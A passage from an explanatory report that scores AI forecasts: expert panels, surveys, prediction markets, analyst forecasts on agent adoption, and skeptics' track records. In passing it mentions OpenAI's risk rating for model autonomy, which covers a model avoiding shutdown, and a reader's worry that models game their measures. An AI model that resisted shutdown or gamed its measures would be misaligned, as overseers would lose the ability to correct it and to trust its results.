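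In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025), the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030. This could happen without any unsupervised work, since asking a chatbot to polish an email also counts as assistance. LEAP also asked when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees will each be worth $10 billion or more. The median expert gives this a 5% chance by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032. This question is more relevant to unsupervised work because five people could hardly check all the work of a company that size, though they could hire contractors.

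Forecasters also disagree about whether AI will greatly speed up AI research. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. Time horizons doubled about every seven months over roughly that period, so by this measure, progress three times as fast would mean doubling every 2.3 months. METR's November estimate of 3.6 months is closer to 2.3 than to seven, and its interval extends down to 2.1.

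Some of LEAP's other questions, like its AGI question, depend on what the panel will later say. In one early question, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and estimated what share of the panel would eventually choose each one. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as probabilities of the three scenarios, then revised its report after readers objected (see the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*). The expected share of panelists who choose a scenario can differ greatly from that scenario's probability. Someone who is sure that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 25%, even if they see almost no chance that rapid progress will be the panel's verdict.

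### The AI 2025 survey

AI Digest, a website that publishes AI explainers, asked mainly about the coming year in its survey *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025). The survey had 421 respondents between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and its posts on X. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, while the median date in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047.

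Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results. The starting scores include those of o3, a model OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 72% | 88% | 81% |
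| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents forecast well for a group that many would have called prone to hype. They were almost exactly right on two benchmarks and too cautious on two others. They were most clearly too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, where the best score rose only a little more than half as far as they expected. *AI 2027* also overestimated progress on that benchmark. Epoch AI finds the shortfall puzzling because 87% of the problems had each been solved by at least one model.

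Respondents could also give a range they thought 80% likely to contain the answer. On SWE-bench Verified, 87% of these ranges contained the result, so respondents judged their uncertainty about right. On revenue, only 58% did, partly because the survey's starting figure used an outdated number for OpenAI from August 2024. Many respondents also underestimated growth. They extrapolated growth of two or three times a year, but revenue grew almost fivefold from its true level at the end of 2024.

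The question closest to agent autonomy was whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for "model autonomy", which covers abilities such as a model improving itself or avoiding shutdown, from low to medium. The median respondent gave this a 65% chance, and OpenAI did raise the rating, for a Brier score of 0.12. But the outcome depended on OpenAI's judgment of its own models. A parallel question about persuasion never resolved, because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April.

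Even forecasts of benchmark scores can be hard to resolve. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the scores at the start and end of the year come from substantially different tests. For FrontierMath, the starting score of 24% was OpenAI's own measurement, but the outcome was based on Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI measured o3 at about 19%, so using its figures for both scores would show more progress over the year than the table does.

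### Benjamin Todd's scorecard

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a writer who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. The table gives his main results, with LEAP's figure for the median expert on LiveCodeBench Pro.

| Measure | What others expected | Todd's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | Just over 3 hours in April |
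| FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Mostly below Todd | 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 14% | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks assisted by AI | 4% at the end of 2025 | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Annualized AI revenue by the end of 2026 | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $225 billion for all frontier companies | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July |
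| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (AI researchers) | 7% chance by December 2027 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | No | No | None so far |

The April date for the time horizon is when Anthropic released Mythos Preview, and METR published its estimate in May.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders expected it slightly too early. Todd was among the bullish forecasters, as he had expected, but his forecast on mathematics was also badly wrong. So was that of LEAP's experts, who in 2025 gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2027. Their forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81 and Todd's gets 0.86, where 1 is the worst possible.

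Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly low benchmark scores can rise. If a score of 2% doubles every four months, it reaches 16% after a year. Someone who sees it rise from 2% to 4% and expects two more points every four months would forecast 8%.

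There are good reasons to discount this scorecard somewhat. Todd chose the questions and scored his own forecasts, and the conclusion fits his March 2025 argument that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. The misses also overlap, because the same improvements in reasoning raise scores in both mathematics and programming.

Scoring in October also tends to make forecasters look too cautious. If a model reaches three hours in April, a forecast of three hours by the end of 2026 is already too low, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until December 31. Todd acknowledges that his own revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out to be too high. The AI 2025 survey avoids this problem because Epoch AI scored every question after the year ended, and the survey's record is more mixed than Todd's.

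But this can't explain FrontierMath, on which AI reached 94% when most forecasters expected less than 32%. Forecasters did underestimate progress on tests of mathematics and coding, and by a wide margin. Their forecasts of effects on society were right about employment, too low for revenue and too high for public concern.

The ranking of forecasters may already be out of date. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon two years earlier than experts did. Among panelists who answered both times, superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's overall impact since the previous summer by about twice as much as experts had. Good forecasters can also fall behind quickly. Cotra, who came third in the AI 2025 survey, retracted her January 2026 forecast within weeks because it had time horizons growing too slowly.

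### Prediction markets and Metaculus

In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it. Manifold works this way but uses play money. Metaculus users enter probabilities instead of trading, so it isn't a market, although people often group it with them. The site combines the probabilities and scores each user once the answer is known.

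One market repeats a question from AI Digest's follow-up survey for 2026. In March 2026, the 63 traders in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* gave a 53% chance to a doubling time below four months and a 5% chance to one above seven. METR's November estimate of 3.6 months is close to the middle of their distribution. These traders seem to have done better than most of LEAP's panelists, but they could see METR's January figures and were forecasting a growth rate that METR had already measured.

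Traders could still lose because of the resolution criterion. The market uses METR's task suite as it stood, or an updated one if it is "a clear successor with comparable difficulty" for tasks of the same length. METR added much longer tasks in November, and the previous time it changed its tasks, growth looked faster as a result. Reasonable judges could disagree about whether the new tasks are comparable, and that decision could move the doubling time into a different bracket.

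Forecasting questions about mathematics can mislead in a similar way. Todd notes that formal acceptance of the Navier–Stokes solution could take several years, so a question that depends on the prize being awarded could resolve as "no" for 2027 even though AI found the proof in 2026.

Disputes like these are worse for distant milestones, because the criteria have had years to diverge from what people care about. Metaculus's best-known AGI question requires, among other things, a system that can assemble a scale model car from written instructions. An AI could do every office job and still fail that test, so the forecast date may depend as much on progress in robotics as on progress in agents. Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that markets and Metaculus cover only a few general-interest questions and that resolution criteria constantly cause trouble.

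*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* puts the central estimates of prediction markets in the 2030s, earlier than those of AI Impacts' survey or LEAP. Prices on contracts that take many years to pay out can stay wrong for a long time, so the traders' financial stake is not a reason to trust the markets more. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI exists by the end of 2040, and its price is 40 cents. A trader who believes the true chance is 50% expects to make 10 cents on each 40, or 25%. Spread over 14 years, that is 1.6% a year, which is less than many savings accounts pay, so the trader would do better not to buy the contract.

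Some of the people with the strongest opinions about AGI have even less reason to trade. They think it would kill everyone or make money nearly worthless, so a contract that pays out when it arrives is of little use to them. Markets that use play money or points also have the problem of delay, because few users care what their score will be in 2040.

AI systems may soon replace human forecasters on short-term questions. Alexander reports that specialized AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions, including those in a Metaculus tournament. They can also answer any question on demand, so a company could ask about its own refund agent instead of looking for a market on AGI. But nobody knows how well they do on less conventional questions, and no forecaster, human or AI, has a track record on questions about advanced AI that take 14 years to resolve.

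## What do industry analysts forecast for companies that adopt agents?

Research firms such as Gartner, Forrester and IDC publish forecasts for managers deciding whether to buy AI agents. They predict how companies will use agents rather than what agents will be able to do. The most quoted forecast is that companies will cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027.

### Where the 40% comes from

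Gartner (2025) made the forecast in a June press release about "agentic AI", the industry's term for AI agents. Gartner cited rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls as the causes. Gartner analyst Anushree Verma said most projects were early experiments driven by hype, and that models couldn't yet pursue complex business goals on their own.

Gartner doesn't explain in the release how it arrived at 40%. It cites a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but the poll measured how much their organizations had invested in agents, which can't show how many projects will fail. Of those polled, 19% reported significant investment, 42% conservative investment and 8% none, and the other 31% were waiting or unsure. AlgeriaTech nevertheless describes the forecast as based on a poll of over 3,400 organizations that had invested in agents.

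The release doesn't specify which projects to count when scoring the forecast. Suppose companies had 100 agent projects in June 2025 and start 300 more by the end of 2027. If they cancel 45 from each group, the cancellation rate is 45% for the original projects and 22.5% for all 400. The release also doesn't specify whether a project counts as canceled if a company pauses it or merges it into another.

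Some of the canceled projects may not involve agents. Gartner warns of "agent washing", in which vendors rebrand chatbots, assistants and older automation software as agents. It estimates that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents are genuine, but the release doesn't list them or give a test for identifying them. If a company buys a relabeled chatbot and later abandons it, the canceled project could count toward the forecast even though it never used an agent.

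Gartner seems to be standing by its forecast that 40% of agentic AI projects will be canceled by the end of 2027. DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026), a Japanese report on a Gartner talk that August, repeats it unchanged. In May, Gartner (2026) also forecast that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps that they discover only after something goes wrong. By autonomous agents it means those that act within set limits while people review exceptions, logs and overall results instead of each decision, which is close to unsupervised work.

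The newer of the two 40% figures is a share of enterprises, and an enterprise with many agents has to demote only one to be included. If each agent has an independent 5% chance of demotion, an enterprise with ten agents has a 40% chance of demoting at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40). The forecast could therefore come true even if 95% of autonomous agents are never demoted.

### Is 40% a lot?

A 40% cancellation rate would be at least twice what surveys have found for software projects in general. In *A Replicated Survey of IT Software Project Failures* (2008), El Emam and Koru found that IT departments had canceled about 16% of software projects in 2005 and 12% in 2007. The Standish Group, a research firm, classed 19% of projects as failures in 2020, meaning that companies canceled them or never used the result.

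But those figures are for ordinary software projects, and Gartner describes most agent projects as experiments, which companies expect to drop more often. In a 2025 survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence, the average company had scrapped 46% of its AI proofs of concept before they reached wide use. A 40% cancellation rate would be normal if Gartner's "projects" are mostly proofs of concept, but a bad sign for agents if they are mostly funded deployments.

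Companies also keep many projects that disappoint them. Gartner found that only 48% of digital initiatives meet or exceed their targets, according to APMdigest. *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Gartner's latest survey of chief information officers puts AI's chance of success at one in five. If four in five agent projects fell short and companies canceled 40% of all projects, half of the disappointing ones would still be running.

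Only 17% of the CIOs had rules for abandoning low-value AI projects already in use. Organizations with such rules were 2.6 times as likely to be among the survey's top performers. The rules may not have caused their success, but the result is a reason not to treat every cancellation as bad news, since stopping a weak project early is probably better management than funding it for years.

### Forecasts of how many agents there will be

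In the same June 2025 release, Gartner predicted that 33% of business software applications would include agentic AI by 2028, up from less than 1% in 2024. Two months later, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. The second forecast is higher and for a date at least a year earlier. Gartner may have used a looser definition of an agent in August, although that release describes the agents as able to perform complex tasks from start to finish.

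The August release also gives its forecast as 40% in the first sentence but "up to 40%" later. The second wording would be true even if the share had stayed at 5%. State of AI, a website that rates the evidence behind such figures, notes that Gartner disclosed no survey size for the forecast. Even a correct forecast would show only that software companies had added agents to their products, whether or not customers had switched them on.

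Gartner predicts that agents will make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, up from 0% in 2024. That percentage depends heavily on what counts as a decision. If a company's 100 employees each make 50 decisions a day, and an agent chooses which department should receive each of 900 incoming emails, the agent makes about 15% of the company's 5,900 daily decisions. Another company could let an agent approve its three largest loans and barely change its percentage.

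Counts of agents have a similar problem. longform.social describes Gartner's estimate of 150,000 agents per organization as a rough figure that combines several surveys and other data. Gartner (2026) predicted in July that by 2028 agents will outnumber salespeople ten to one, but fewer than 40% of salespeople will say agents made them more productive. If both predictions come true, the number of agents will be a poor measure of how much work they do.

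### Forrester, IDC and Deloitte

Forrester's forecasts usually have an earlier deadline. TechTarget quotes a Forrester analyst as saying the firm expects each prediction to come true within 12 months. Forrester's *Predictions 2025* forecast that three out of four firms building ambitious agent systems on their own would fail. A companion piece on automation, also called *Predictions 2025*, forecast that generative AI would run less than 1% of core business processes.

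Forrester reviewed the first of these in *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?*. It emphasized the words "on their own" and contrasted the few firms running simple systems they built themselves with the vast majority of agent uses reaching production. This contrast can't establish a 75% failure rate, because it doesn't show how many firms tried to build their own. If nine in ten successful systems come from vendors, that may be because nine in ten companies bought from one.

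Forrester's *Predictions 2026* forecast that enterprises would delay 25% of their planned AI spending until 2027. As evidence, it cited a survey in which only 15% of AI decision-makers reported that AI had raised their organization's earnings. The survey gives a reason to expect delays, but it doesn't explain why the figure would be 25%.

The consulting and accounting firm Deloitte forecast in November 2024 that 25% of companies using generative AI would start agent pilots in 2025, and 50% by 2027. IDC forecast in October 2025 that 40% of job roles at the world's 2,000 largest companies would involve working with agents by 2026. In research that Microsoft sponsored, IDC also forecast that there would be 1.3 billion agents by 2028.

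| Forecast | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner: most business applications have an AI assistant | End of 2025 | Plausible, but no public count |
| Forrester: three in four firms building agent systems alone fail | End of 2025 | No public count of attempts |
| Forrester: generative AI runs under 1% of core business processes | End of 2025 | Plausible, but no public count |
| Deloitte: 25% of companies using generative AI start agent pilots | End of 2025 | Passed, at least among large companies |
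| Gartner: 40% of business applications include agents | End of 2026 | Due this month, no public count |
| IDC: 40% of job roles at the largest companies involve agents | 2026 | Due, no public count |
| Forrester: enterprises delay 25% of planned AI spending | End of 2026 | Doubtful |
| Gartner: 40% of enterprises demote or decommission autonomous agents | 2027 | Open |
| Gartner: companies cancel over 40% of agent projects | End of 2027 | Open, with no agreed way to count |
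| Gartner: agents make 15% of daily work decisions | 2028 | Open, with no agreed way to count |
| IDC: 1.3 billion agents | 2028 | Open |

Forrester's forecast that buyers would delay a quarter of their planned AI spending is doubtful because spending rose so fast. Gartner puts worldwide AI spending in 2026 at $2.59 trillion, up 47%, according to National CIO Review. If buyers did delay a quarter, they had planned to spend $3.45 trillion, nearly double the 2025 total. But Gartner's figure includes the data centers that technology companies are building, so a typical bank or retailer could still have delayed its own spending.

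None of these forecasts includes a probability, so they have no Brier scores. Of the forecasts in the table, only Deloitte's has clearly come true, and it was too low for large companies.

### Pilots, production and unsupervised use

Surveys of adoption from the same months of 2025 gave figures from 10% to 75%, mostly because they asked different companies different questions. The US Census Bureau's business survey, which includes very small firms such as restaurants and plumbers, found that just under 10% of firms were using any kind of AI to produce goods or services in August 2025. McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025*, which surveyed nearly 2,000 people, found that 62% of organizations were at least experimenting with agents, but only 23% were expanding their use of an agent somewhere in the business.

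Gartner ran two surveys in May and June 2025. One surveyed 360 managers of business applications, all at organizations with at least 250 employees (Gartner, 2025). The other had 2,501 respondents, mainly CIOs (Gartner, 2025), and Gartner repeated it a year later with 2,002 respondents. Databricks, a data software company, reported figures for more than 20,000 organizations, according to Tech & Business.

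| Stage | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Piloting, deploying or already using some kind of agent | Gartner, application managers, mid-2025 | 75% |
| Have deployed agents | Gartner, CIOs, mid-2025 | 17% |
| Have deployed agents | Gartner, CIOs, mid-2026 | 37% |
| Have agents in production | Databricks, 2026 report | 19% |
| Considering, piloting or deploying agents that need no human oversight | Gartner, application managers, mid-2025 | 15% |

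The two CIO surveys allow a better test than most of the forecasts do. In 2025, 17% of CIOs had deployed agents and another 42% planned to within 12 months, which would have brought the total to 59% by mid-2026. Gartner's *CIO Planning for 2027* (2026) reports that the actual figure was 37%, so adoption rose by slightly less than half of what the CIOs had planned.

In the 2026 survey, another 34% of organizations planned to deploy agents within a year. If the same fraction follow through as before, about 53% will have agents in mid-2027, rather than the 71% expected if all of them do. This estimate is rough because the surveys had different respondents. Adoption still more than doubled in a year, which is fast for business software, though well short of what organizations had planned.

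Gartner's forecast that 40% of enterprises will demote autonomous agents presumably means 40% of the enterprises that run them. That is far fewer companies than 40% of all enterprises, since the 37% figure indicates that most had not deployed any agents in mid-2026.

Unsupervised use is the least common stage and the hardest to measure. Gartner's 15% includes companies that were only considering unsupervised agents, so the share using them was smaller. Databricks defines agents as systems that complete multi-step tasks without human intervention, but a person can still check the result before anyone uses it. The best academic evidence is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 306 practitioners and studied 20 cases in depth. It found that 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% depended mainly on people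 to evaluate their work. Most agents that CIOs count as deployed are therefore probably still supervised.

Few companies report large benefits so far. In the 2026 survey, 13% of CIOs reported significant or transformational value from AI. *Only 3% of Organizations Hit AI ROI Goals, Gartner Finds* (Blake, 2026) reports that 3% of organizations met their targets for productivity and cost savings, although 85% planned to spend more in 2027. The 3% partly reflects how ambitious the targets were. In a McKinsey survey that Blake cites, 80% of individuals said AI had made them more productive, but only 6% of companies counted as high performers.

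### Did 95% of AI pilots fail?

*The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report from MIT's NANDA project, found that 95% of organizations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. Headline writers turned this into a claim that 95% of pilots fail.

The report's own figures don't support that claim. It found that 60% of organizations had evaluated AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had tried one in a pilot, and 5% had successfully put one into use. That means a quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot succeeded. The headline also counts as failures the 80% that never ran one. For general-purpose chatbots, 50% of organizations had run a pilot and 40% had succeeded, or four out of five of those that ran one.

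The sample was also small. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 executives at conferences and reviewed about 300 announced projects. If the 5% came from the interviews, it represents two or three organizations. A tool counted as successful only if users or executives said it had made a marked and lasting difference to productivity or profits, so a tool with a modest benefit could count as having none. The report covers generative AI in general, so it is weak evidence about agents. The NANDA project also develops infrastructure for networks of agents, and the report recommends tools that remember and learn, as agents might.

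### Who pays for the forecasts

Analysts have commercial reasons to make both optimistic and pessimistic forecasts, because a forecast of rapid adoption encourages companies to buy software and a forecast of failure encourages them to buy advice. Gartner sells research to both buyers and sellers of technology. In an August 2025 release, it told software executives that they had three to six months to set a strategy for agents, then directed clients to its reports on the subject. Hyland gives away Gartner's research on agents to attract customers. Forrester advised companies to hire service providers instead of building agents alone, and it offers clients guidance sessions.

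The numbers may still be accurate, but these interests are a reason to give more weight to surveys that repeat the same question than to a percentage with no published method. The surveys have flaws too. For example, TechInformed points out that one Gartner release on returns from AI doesn't define a positive return. But a flaw that stays the same every year distorts a trend less than it distorts a single figure, so the rise from 17% to 37% is probably more reliable than either number alone.

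The reasons behind a forecast can also be useful, even when its percentage isn't. A buyer worried about agent washing can ask the vendor to show the product completing one of the buyer's own tasks without help. Before the pilot begins, the buyer can write down which result would end it. Only 31% of the CIOs in Gartner's 2026 survey had rules for this.

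## What did skeptics predict, and how have their predictions held up?

Industry analysts mostly doubt that companies will use agents well. Other skeptics doubt the technology itself. They expected language models to stay unreliable or never learn to plan. Some gave dates, so their forecasts can be graded the same way as those of company leaders.

The best-known skeptics are Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who once founded a machine learning company; Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025; Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University; and Rodney Brooks, who keeps the scorecard on driverless cars. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was a milder skeptic until November 2026. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still expects full automation to take until about 2040.

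| Date | Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Brooks: the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning emerges between 2023 and 2027 | Right, if language models count |
| January 2022 | LeCun: text alone never teaches a model that pushing a table moves the objects on it | Wrong by 2023 |
| Early 2024 | Kambhampati: language models can't plan by themselves | Wrong for simple plans by September 2024 |
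| January 2025 | Marcus: agents stay far from reliable through 2025 | Right |
| January 2025 | LeCun: within five years, nobody sensible builds AI systems around today's kind of language model | Open until January 2030 |
| June 2025 | Patel: even odds that AI can do a small business's taxes by 2028 | Open |
| June 2025 | Patel: even odds that AI learns on the job as well as a person by 2032 | Open, though he now expects it sooner |
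| July 2025 or later | Marcus: Eric Schmidt's forecast of AI mathematicians within a year is "pure fantasy" | Wrong |
| For 2026 | Marcus: no AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Open, right so far |
| November 2026 | Erdil: about a 20% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Open |

### Unreliable agents in 2025

In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus made 25 forecasts for 2025 and sorted them by confidence. He predicted with high confidence that agents would be "endlessly hyped throughout 2025 but far from reliable", except possibly in very narrow uses.

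Early that year Marcus argued that nobody can build a reliable agent without first solving hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things as fact. In *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, Marcus (2025) added that agents imitate the words people use while doing a task without understanding what it means to delete a database, so each extra step is another chance to go wrong. He pointed to a test in which models kept a company's accounts using a year of real data, and their errors grew over time.

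The forecast held for 2025. Marcus never said how reliable an agent would have to be, but agents would probably have missed any reasonable threshold. Even Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best coding models at the end of the year, failed one in five tasks that take a person 49 minutes. Consumer agents were worse. In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes trying and failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website. He also notes that no product did for other kinds of work what Claude Code did for programming.

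Marcus's forecast has held up better than his reason for it, hallucination. Claude still made mistakes in 2026, but tests caught enough of them for it to translate the Bun project. Agents that hallucinate can therefore still be useful where a program can check their work. Hallucination remains a serious problem for agents that manage someone's calendar or bank account, which are the kind Marcus mostly had in mind.

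Marcus later counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence forecasts for 2025 as correct. If "high confidence" means 90%, his average Brier score is 0.06, which is excellent. But in many of the 17, he predicted that something would continue, such as copyright lawsuits. Four of the 17 (on reliability, hallucination, reasoning mistakes and agents) were so closely related that they were likely to be right or wrong together.

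The count also leaves out the eight forecasts Marcus was less sure of. One was that 2025 "could well be" the year when the valuations of major AI companies started to fall. OpenAI's valuation instead rose from a little over $150 billion to $500 billion by October. For 2026, he predicted that people would come to see 2025 as the peak of the bubble. He added that valuations might rise before they fell, so nothing that happened in 2026 could prove him wrong.

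### "Pure fantasy"

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said on a podcast released on July 17, 2025, that AI "worldclass mathematicians" were likely to emerge within a year, and world-class programmers within one or two (Moonshots, 2025). He reasoned that mathematics and programming use much simpler languages than ordinary speech, and that models can practice them endlessly without data from the outside world. According to Todd, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

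In May 2026, two months before Schmidt's deadline, an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, was resolved on July 19, two days after the deadline, and mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. In November, Claude and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*).

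Schmidt was right about solving problems, to within a couple of months. If his "likely" means 70%, his Brier score is 0.09 (lower is better), while reading "pure fantasy" as a 5% chance gives a score of 0.90.

A stricter grader could say that a world-class mathematician also asks good questions and builds new theories, which AI has barely begun to do. Many mathematicians care more about that work, and Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reports that they found little to learn from the Navier–Stokes solution. But this objection is about how much of Schmidt's forecast came true, and at least half of it did within 14 months, so the forecast wasn't a fantasy.

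Another objection was that OpenAI's proof uses an outside force to drive the fluid, when many mathematicians were more interested in what happens without one. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, explains that the proof seems to qualify for the $1 million prize only through a controversial loophole. The objection lasted about two months, until Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a heavily AI-assisted proof in November that needs no outside force.

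More careful skeptics were surprised too. In an interview with Epoch AI published by March 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that models could not do any task that takes a human six months. He expected high-quality mathematical research to follow once they could do software projects of that size. The two did arrive at about the same time, but within months.

After the geometry result, Marcus wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" that success on easily checked mathematics carries over to everything else. This is a much better argument than "pure fantasy", but he overstates it, because agents' rapid gains on the Remote Labor Index, whose freelance projects people have to judge, are some evidence of broader progress. Still, an agent that fails five projects in six is far from matching AI's success in mathematics.

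### Arguments that language models can't do it

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. LeCun's main argument, which he made in talks from 2023 onward, is that if each token has some chance of leading away from a correct answer, a long answer will almost certainly go wrong. He thought fixing this would require a major redesign.

LeCun's calculation, like other simple calculations of compounding errors, assumes that any error ruins the result. The Navier–Stokes proof would have been impossible if one bad token could ruin it. LeCun was therefore wrong about long tasks, at least where tests or a proof checker can expose mistakes. His argument is still reasonable for work in which an early error looks correct and everything later depends on it.

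In a 2022 interview, Yann LeCun said that even a future "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes down anything so obvious. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions easily. He has also predicted that the industry will abandon today's language models by 2030, and it is too early to judge that forecast. He left Meta to start a company that builds an alternative.

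In a 2024 paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati and his colleagues made the narrower, more testable claim that language models can't plan or check their own plans. They recommended having the model propose plans and a separate program verify them. Their evidence included GPT-4's results on puzzles about stacking blocks in a given order. GPT-4 solved about a third, but almost none when the researchers replaced the familiar words with meaningless ones, which suggested that it was recalling similar examples rather than planning.

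Then OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Kambhampati's own group found in September 2024 that it solved 98% of the ordinary puzzles and 53% of the disguised ones, but only about 24% of puzzles that needed 20 to 40 steps. Within a year, the claim that language models can't plan had proved wrong for short plans.

His recommendation has held up much better than his claim. The longest projects that agents have completed are mathematical proofs and software translations, and in both a separate program checks what the model proposes. The models improved at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the checkers helped. Nature reports that many of the advances in mathematics came from systems based on general-purpose models, so the labs didn't need to build a special planning system for each field.

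Brooks raised an objection similar to Marcus's in a 2023 interview, saying that language models are good at producing what an answer should sound like, which is different from what it should be. He gave no date, so the remark can't be scored. His best forecast about AI is from 2018, when he wrote that the next big thing would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and that somebody was already working on it. In 2024 he counted that forecast as a success because of ChatGPT.

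### The ability Patel thought was missing

In June 2025, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) argued that the main obstacle was the lack of continual learning, or getting better at a job by doing it. Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast. He rated them "5/10" at tasks such as choosing clips, and they didn't improve because they lost whatever they had learned about his preferences between sessions. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by dismissing each student after the first mistake and leaving written instructions for the next one.

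Two Anthropic researchers told Patel that by the end of 2026, a user would be able to tell an agent to do their taxes and leave it to find the receipts, chase missing invoices and file the form, asking only about unusual cases. He said he would bet against this and gave even odds for 2028. The researchers' deadline is this month. No public test matches the task, but the best models still fall short of Epoch AI's employee standard for ordinary office work, so Patel seems likely to be right.

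By December 2025, Patel was more confident. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), he considered the argument that companies only need to automate AI research, because the automated researchers would then discover how to learn from experience. He called this "super implausible" for researchers without a child's learning abilities. He also thought models were getting more impressive at the pace optimists predicted, but more useful at the pace skeptics predicted.

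Eleven months later, Patel accepted the argument he had rejected. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

AI's results in mathematics changed his mind more than any progress on continual learning did. AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without showing much ability to ask deep questions, so he concluded that a system with serious gaps could still do extraordinary research. He thinks such a system is even better suited to AI research than to mathematics. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new training method works, which it can measure, while mathematicians want to understand why something is true.

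A reader, Cindy Wu, told Patel that someone has to turn vague goals into measures that a model can't game, and that this is most of the work of building AGI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that past breakthroughs proved useful well beyond the task they were first tested on. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation.

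This reply is convincing for improvements that show up quickly in such measurements. It is less convincing for choosing which large, expensive experiments to run, because the benefits may take months to appear. METR found that AI at Anthropic still needs people to make major contributions to the most important parts of training.

Patel still thinks AI can't learn on the job, but he now thinks companies can get around the problem. His 2025 example of such learning was a video editor who knows his tastes after six months. In November 2026, he said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. His earlier claim about usefulness has held up less well. He had measured usefulness by revenue, and the leading AI companies' revenue more than tripled between the end of 2025 and July 2026.

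### Who still doubts, and about what

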